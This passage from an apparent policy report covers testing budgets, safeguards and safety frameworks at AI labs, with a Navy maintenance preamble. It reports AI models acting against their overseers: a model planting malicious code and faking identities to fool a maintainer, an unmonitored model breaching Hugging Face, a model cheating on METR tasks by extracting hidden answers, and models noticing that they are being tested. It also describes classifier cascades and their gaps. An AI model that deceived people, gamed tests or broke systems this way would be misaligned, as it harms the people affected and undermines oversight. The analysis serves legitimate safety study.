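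The best recent evidence on the programme is the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), which examined maintenance oversight on three Virginia-class submarines and found it effective. In June 2023, Navy inspectors had rated USS New Hampshire's SUBSAFE work below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of which needed immediate correction. The crew fixed the problems, and a checklist showed that no urgent ones remained before the submarine sailed. NAVSEA's audits of the office that manages attack submarines produced five recommendations in 2024 and ten in 2025, and the office had closed all but one by April 2026. The increase could mean worse compliance or more thorough auditing.

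These findings are reassuring about routine maintenance, but the evaluators did not cover new construction, where the pressure is greatest. They also worked mainly from records and interviews, so they would probably not have caught another fraud like the one in Tacoma.

A reorganisation of submarine building may have a larger effect. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher took office on 23 February 2026 as the Pentagon's first submarine "czar", answering directly to the deputy defence secretary. He is responsible for delivering the first Columbia-class submarine by 2028, which he called a "wicked heavy lift".

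Two trade publications suggest that Gaucher also controls technical decisions. In DefenseScoop's *How technology and acquisition reform are propelling Navy submarine production*, an article sponsored by a defence contractor, a Navy official said the director of submarine programmes now holds technical, contracting and milestone authority. The official argued that separate approvals had slowed the work and that one accountable person could give shipyards faster answers. According to GovCon Wire (2026), William Toti, a Pentagon adviser, described the role similarly and included safety among Gaucher's responsibilities.

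That is a reasonable way to settle many disputes about contracts and budgets. But if it also applies to SUBSAFE waivers, the officer responsible for the delivery date would have power over the engineers who can delay delivery. Neither publication reports that it does, and "technical authority" may have a narrower meaning in their accounts. In April 2026 the Department of War Inspector General still described SUBSAFE as the responsibility of NAVSEA's commander. However, the evaluators' evidence on the three submarines runs only to January, before Gaucher took office.

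On 13 August 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 120 days (until about 11 December) to submit a plan for reforming NAVSEA, according to Fabey's *Trump wants plans to establish a new public shipyard*.

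## Time and money for testing AI models before release

An AI lab in a hurry can shorten its tests, as the Osprey's managers did when they cut the number of planned flight-test conditions from 103 to 33. Outside groups have often had about a week to test leading models. The lab usually decides how much time they get, along with the staff, computing power and model access available for testing.

### What an evaluation budget buys

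Testing an AI model mostly means giving it tasks and grading what it does. A computer can do nearly all the work of a question-and-answer test in an afternoon. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a long task in many steps. Agents take longer to test because testers have to build an environment for them to act in, such as a mock company network with security flaws to find.

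Some of the budget pays people to check the results, because a faulty test can make a capable model look weak. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company corrected some of the model's scores 19 days after publishing them on 3 September because it had set up a test of health questions wrongly. That test did not measure dangerous abilities, but a similar mistake in one that does could hide them.

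Testers also try to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, extra training or more attempts. They call this elicitation. If they skip it, they may report that a model can't do something that a determined user will get it to do a month after release.

The version of a model that testers receive also affects how much they can learn. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that one pre-release model refused so many questions that it limited the analysis. A refusal shows little about what information a model could provide, and someone may later find a way around it, so testers also want a version without the safeguards.

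Models can also change while testing is under way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A tester who saw only the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

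### How many trials are enough

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3% and n is 100, that chance is about 5%. After 100 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking the natural logarithm of both sides. When p is small, the logarithm of (1 − p) is roughly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

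| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A lab that sees no failures in 300 trials of a test can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but if it cuts the test to 100 trials, it can only rule out a rate above 3%. It would report zero failures in both cases, so a reader who didn't check the number of trials would not notice the cut.

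Small failure rates matter because attackers can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who did only ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions.

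The 3/n rule can make a test look stronger than it is. A model that handles one request will probably handle 300 rewordings of it, so those rewordings don't count as 300 independent trials. The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that the model behaves during testing as it would in use. It gives no bound for untested conditions. Ten thousand conversations without a failure would not put a bound on the failure rate of the same model working as an agent with internet access.

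### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how much a model's score depends on the computing power testers allow. They measured computing power in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five tests, let them submit answers repeatedly and had them attempt each task several times.

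| Test | Usual upper budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
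| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More computing power did not help on every test. The two software tests already had large budgets. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing even with hundreds of times more tokens. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 points without that feedback, which a user with no answer key could not give.

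The results for hacking are more worrying. AISI ran ten models on 71 cyber challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, so the test did not measure the most they could do, and an attacker who paid for more tokens could have gone further.

Newer models generally made better use of the larger budgets. A budget that was generous for last year's model may therefore understate what this year's model can do, even if the lab has cut nothing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would let readers see whether a model's score had stopped rising as the budget grew.

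### What a test run costs

Simple tests are cheap. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 504 question-and-answer runs cost about $130, or 26 cents each. Testing agents costs more because they reread their earlier work at every step. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 often more than doubled its token use. The whole project cost $11,364.

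In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a set of 640 agent tests cost $3,114 at list prices, or $1,394 with the discount that providers give for text a model has recently processed. *InferenceBench* (2026), which has agents speed up other AI models, reports that a full set of 12 runs costs between $70 and $1,650, depending mainly on the model. These are not safety tests, but safety tests with runs of similar length should cost about the same.

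At the top InferenceBench price of about $138 a run, 300 trials would cost $41,000 and 30,000 would cost $4.1 million. The smaller sum could use up a university group's budget. Either would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, so a leading lab that runs too few trials is probably trying to save time rather than money.

Even a rich lab cannot answer every question about a model by spending more money. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure and cost more than $400 million. For very rare and severe failures, testers have to look for the conditions that would cause them, which takes experts' time.

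Outsiders often cannot reproduce the labs' results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that some of Anthropic's main results depend on private methods and large computing budgets, and that this is common across the industry.

### Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post later reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people told the paper that safety staff felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

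OpenAI disputed the criticism but not the timing. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, Futurism reported. In the Post's article, carried by the Sun Journal, a member of the testing team said that a week had been enough, though "squeezed", and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

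Some of the testing happened outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March until late June, including about ten weeks before the launch. The complaint was about the newer tests for catastrophic risks. The party invitations show that managers had set a launch date before they had the results of those tests. But companies plan most launches that way, and the invitations don't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result.

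In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

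When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on which risks to test for, but did not address testing time. Still, the comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because testers in 2022 and 2023 had to invent many methods that later testers could reuse. The claim about fewer resources is harder to dismiss, although it comes from anonymous sources.

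### Days of outside access

Published access times support the reports of short testing, at least for outside evaluators. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list. Miclchen had an AI model collect statements from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked them. The list includes METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

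| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI | less than 1 week |
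| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models did not decline steadily. It rose from six days to three weeks, then fell to two weeks. The list is also incomplete because many labs and testers never say how long a test took. Labs usually spend longer on their own tests. Still, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that outside testers often get little time, limited access and limited information, which can make their results less reliable.

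Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a short testing window helping to prevent a test. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, which quotes the system card, reports that the model often detected that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, so Apollo needed new experiments. It expected these to take a long time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card.

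More days of testing would not have solved the whole problem. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo argues that testers who can only send a model prompts and read its replies are losing the ability to detect deception, and that they should also have access to the model's internal workings.

In June 2026, cheating made it difficult for METR (2026) to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

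The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based partly on scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the general trend in AI, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

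OpenAI was fairly generous with access, giving METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR did not say how long it had for testing or blame a lack of time, but with several more weeks, testers could have repaired some of the tasks and rerun them.

### Tests that stopped for other reasons

Some gaps in testing in 2026 had little to do with cost or haste. Anthropic stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing on 30 July that they had caused breaches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company also paused some outside cyber tests after AISI's runs with Mythos 5. Stopping a test that might harm real systems is sensible, but the lab then loses the evidence the test would have provided. Money for secure test environments is therefore part of the evaluation budget, because a lab without them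 may have to choose between a dangerous test and no test.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ticong pointed out that AISI had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to American organisations too.

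Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, quoted a senior US official as saying this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had already launched the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. American testers may have examined them thoroughly, but AISI lost the chance to find problems before the public did.

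### The case for automated testing

A lab can reasonably argue that a week of testing now achieves more than a month did in 2023. Computers can run thousands of trials at once, AI models can grade them, and the lab can reuse the tests on its next model. If a lab runs the same tests with more trials, spending fewer days on them need not weaken the result.

OpenAI has published evidence for one automated method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, don't resemble ordinary use, and are easy for a model to recognise. The OpenAI team instead took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They could then count the bad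 replies and compare the rate with the rate after release.

The method worked well for common problems. It correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of error would become more or less frequent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, as The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) explains. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million messages a day could produce 500 such replies daily. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate would take 600,000 messages with no such reply.

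OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls its method a "complementary signal". In posts that PulseAugur copied, the company said that traditional tests and attempts by people to break a model "remain essential, especially for rare or severe risks".

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by simulating more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. If a behaviour never appeared in a sample of that size, its rate would probably be below about one in 18,000, but only on tasks like those of OpenAI's staff. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

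Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows why the test setting matters. At launch, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misbehaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. AISI then gave the model internet access, turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards and recorded the unauthorised actions described above. In later simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of Mythos 5's runs. The company cautioned that those simulations do not predict real-world behaviour, and AISI's setup did not resemble commercial use. These findings could all be accurate, because a model with a low average level of misbehaviour in one set of situations may still misbehave often in another.

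Automation is therefore a good reason to spend fewer days repeating tests on a model much like the last one. It saves less time on a model with new abilities, because people still have to work out what could go wrong, build a test for it and read enough of the results to know whether the test worked. AI can help with that work too, but Apollo still expected to need more time than it had for Claude Opus 4.6.

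### The EU's guideline of 20 working days

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) contains the most detailed official guidance on evaluation budgets. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

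Labs that sign the code agree to give their testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse each evaluation. For example, the code suggests that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". AEF-1, a standard from the same year for outside evaluations, calls 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

The code also requires enough staff and computing power for long and repeated test runs. Engineers must have the resources to find bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, testers must get the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also match the skill and effort of the people who might misuse the model, which could take a lot of work. The code's security rules, for example, are based on an attack by ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

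Signatories must also bring in independent outside testers and give them adequate time and resources. A lab can skip this if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 could have met the 20-day guideline for outside testers. METR received it 20 working days before release, although its own work took three weeks. AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. That does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum and can include preparation before the model arrives. Charnock and colleagues also complain that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

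### What labs do not publish

No leading lab appears to publish what it spends on evaluation, either in dollars or as a share of a model's development cost. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether testing has kept pace with the models' growing cost and ability. Labs also rarely say how many days their own staff spent on each dangerous-capability test.

Some labs have published safety reports late or left a model out of them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. A late report does not mean the tests were late, but customers were using the models before outsiders could check how they had been tested.

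The hardest cuts to detect are tests that a lab planned and then dropped. GAO could count the Osprey's missing tests because the Navy had written down which tests it planned to fly. A system card normally describes the tests a lab ran, not the ones it planned. If labs published their planned tests, with the number of trials and the computing budget for each, readers could see which tests were dropped and work out how much risk the remaining trials could not rule out.

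## AI safeguards and written safety commitments under cost pressure

After testing a model, a lab can still save money by running fewer or cheaper safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or by rewriting the policy that specifies which safeguards it needs. Anthropic has made one filter more than 20 times cheaper and published measurements of how well the new version protects. Changes to written commitments are harder for outsiders to judge, because labs rarely publish anything comparable about them.

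### What safeguards cost

AI labs screen much of their traffic with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous requests and replies. A classifier uses computing power to read each conversation, can delay the answer, and sometimes blocks a harmless question, such as one from a chemistry student. A lab can reuse test results until the model changes, but it pays to run a classifier on every conversation it screens, so the more users it has, the more it could save by cutting back on screening.

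A smaller safeguard can work better than a larger one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several guards. One with only 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cut successful attacks by 54% and the guarded model's usefulness by 0.8%. Another with 7 billion parameters cut successful attacks by only 19% and usefulness by 8.9%. A lab may therefore have a wasteful safeguard that it can replace without losing protection, and value engineering is meant to find such replacements.

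### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to block help with weapons such as chemical weapons. One read the user's request, and the other read the model's reply as it was generated. With both running, the model refused more than 95% of automated jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards), compared with 14% without the classifiers. They added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

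People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a method that worked on most of the test questions. But that prototype refused harmless requests far more often, so its result does not directly apply to the cheaper version.

Anthropic's researchers then redesigned the system in stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested each design by paying people to attack it. They counted a weakness as high-risk if attackers used it to get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

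| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | High-risk weaknesses | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

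Anthropic's team first adopted a classifier that read the request and reply together, which missed less but cost 50% more to run. Most of the later saving came from using it on fewer conversations. If a first check costs *a* per conversation, a second costs *b*, and the first passes a fraction *f* of conversations to the second, the average cost per conversation is *a* + *fb*. Anthropic's small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of conversations, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the larger one's cost.

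More than three-quarters of that cost came from the first check. The team replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no cost and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This eightfold reduction matches the paper's figure.

The paper gives only relative costs for the new system. Multiplying the original system's 23.7% by the new system's relative cost of 3.5% gives about 0.8%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's figure is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would make up a bigger share of the cost of running a small model.

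Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, measured against the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Measured against the newer build of the same design, shown in the table, the drop is only about a third. The version that uses a small classifier instead of the probe refused even fewer harmless requests.

The results are fairly strong evidence against a large loss of protection and weaker evidence of a gain. If the final system were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have exposed between three and four high-risk weaknesses on average, but testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also limited because the team changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

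No attack in the programme got the final system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four attacks had managed this against the older design. Expert testers outside the programme found attacks that worked across the questions on the two-classifier version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, but outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also attacked versions of the system.

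The drawback of this saving is that, in any such design, the stronger classifier receives only the conversations that the first check flags, as *Exstill* (2026) points out. If the probe misses an attack, nothing later in the system will catch it. When the probe does flag a conversation, the system combines both scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's predictions matched the larger classifier's less closely than another ordinary classifier's did, so the probe and the larger classifier are less likely to fail for the same reason.

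This is close to how value engineering is supposed to work. The team defined what the safeguard had to do, measured protection at each stage and published the results, including the higher cost of an intermediate design. Nobody at Grenfell did anything similar before replacing zinc panels with aluminium.

Google has used the same approach for its Gemini models. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model and does better than that model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was making a probe built for short inputs work on long ones, so a lab that tested only short conversations could have missed a serious loss of protection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first check ruled out most candidates.

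### OpenAI's monitoring costs

Monitoring AI agents at work can cost much more than filtering conversations. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

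OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, provided the lab knows which work is dangerous. Pachocki blamed misjudgement rather than cost, though monitoring fewer runs also saved computing power.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. If an investigator finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

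OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Anyone looking for savings will notice a cost that large, and Anthropic's experience suggests that OpenAI could reduce it a lot. But the monitor has to follow long sequences of actions, and a missed breach can cost far more than the computing power saved. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

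### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team after both its leaders resigned. Jan Leike, one of the two, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

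Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20% of computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. These people said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20%. Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge was too vague for outsiders to check. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The pledge also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 300 a year later, the 5% reading would give the team 5 units a year, less than 2% of the new total. The 1% or 2% reported by the New Yorker could therefore represent a large shortfall or a small one, depending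 on which total the magazine's sources meant.

Fortune's sources gave a more damaging account because they described refused requests as well as a percentage. OpenAI later said the pledge covered AI safety in general, not just Superalignment. That would let it count other teams' work, but it has not published accounts showing whether the total reached 20%. A useful pledge would have specified the total, the yearly amount, the work that counted and someone outside the research budget to check it.

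### OpenAI's 2025 framework

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had one. A lab can drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework, just as the Osprey's managers could delete tests without a waiver by changing the plan.

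OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced those scores. Before release, a model with High capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical capability in any tracked area, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

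Even before the new rule, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its score enough. The important change is in how OpenAI judges the safeguards. The 2023 version required the company to run the same tests with and without them and compare the results with written definitions of each risk level. The word "sufficiently" in the new rule leaves more to the company's judgement.

OpenAI also moved individual thresholds, some up and some down.

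| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, Critical | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects | Can do so in many well-defended critical systems | Tighter, because a model reaches it sooner |
| AI research, Critical | Can do AI research alone, such as finding a way to double computing efficiency | Outperforms human researchers, or speeds up progress fivefold for months | Looser |
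| Biological weapons, High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or a novice create one | Helps a novice create a known threat | Looser for experts, whose new threats now count only at Critical |
| Persuasion | Release depended on the risk score | Other company policies apply | Looser |
| Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | Barely covered | Safeguards required for large-scale use if cyber capability is High | Tighter |

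OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made the update because it was releasing models more often, more labs were building advanced ones, and it had learned from experience. It also introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe a model's protections and how well they work.

The announcement did not identify who approved the new version. For decisions about individual models, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on how the company approves changes to it.

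*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a mixed assessment, consistent with the table. It describes the new structure as more sensible and supports the attention to misaligned models, but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Without that, it says, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Clauses about competitors

The 2025 revision also let OpenAI lower its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2023 framework's conditions for release included no such rule. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max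 Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Two safeguards on the same model back each other up because an attacker has to beat both, but an attacker can avoid one lab's safeguards by using another lab's less protected model. If a rival already offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, OpenAI's filter annoys its own customers and prevents little harm.

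That argument works only for misuse, and only if the two models are about equally capable. It does not apply to a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because each additional unmonitored model adds its own risk. Hugging Face would have been no safer if another lab's models had also been unmonitored. The clause in OpenAI's announcement does not distinguish between these two kinds of harm.

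Repeated use of the clause could also lower standards across the industry. If each lab had to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one, a single reckless release could loosen the rules for all of them. The requirement to announce an adjustment is therefore the most valuable of the four conditions, because it would give governments and customers a chance to respond.

Two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind had similarly warned that it might not adopt the measures unless other companies adopted similar ones. It attached no conditions like OpenAI's, so the company could invoke the warning more easily and outsiders would find its use harder to check.

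### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models or delay their release if it could not build the safeguards they required. Such a promise gives everyone in the company a reason to finish the safeguards on time, since the next model depends on them.

Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself. Anthropic's commitments centre on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for better protection, and on Risk Reports about the dangers of its models. The policy also includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

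Anthropic keeps part of its old promise in an appendix on competitors, which says it would still delay development if it believed it was clearly ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. That commitment can lapse if a rival catches up, even if the risk is unchanged, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the revision to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It argued that one developer might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that pausing while less careful developers continued might not make the world safer. Under the previous version's rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake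 in the company and chooses some of its directors. This is more outside involvement than OpenAI described, though the Trust only advised.

The Risk Reports and external review are new obligations, and they could expose problems that a promise to pause would not. But they replace that promise with disclosure requirements. A Risk Report can accurately describe an unacceptable danger without requiring anyone to stop. Disclosure is most useful if others can act on it, but the new policy gives outside reviewers no power to block a model.

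*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, accepts that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments nobody will follow. It describes the new documents as valuable for transparency, although they rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The main risk it raises is that other companies could use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

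By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, which still has the appendix on competitors. Frequent small updates can reflect care, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know which promises were in force when a given model came out.

### Google DeepMind's latest version

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and most of the reported changes tightened it. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, reports that the company added another set of capability levels, called TCLs, and a stricter security standard, Security Level 2+. The company also merged the sections on misaligned models and on AI that speeds up AI research.

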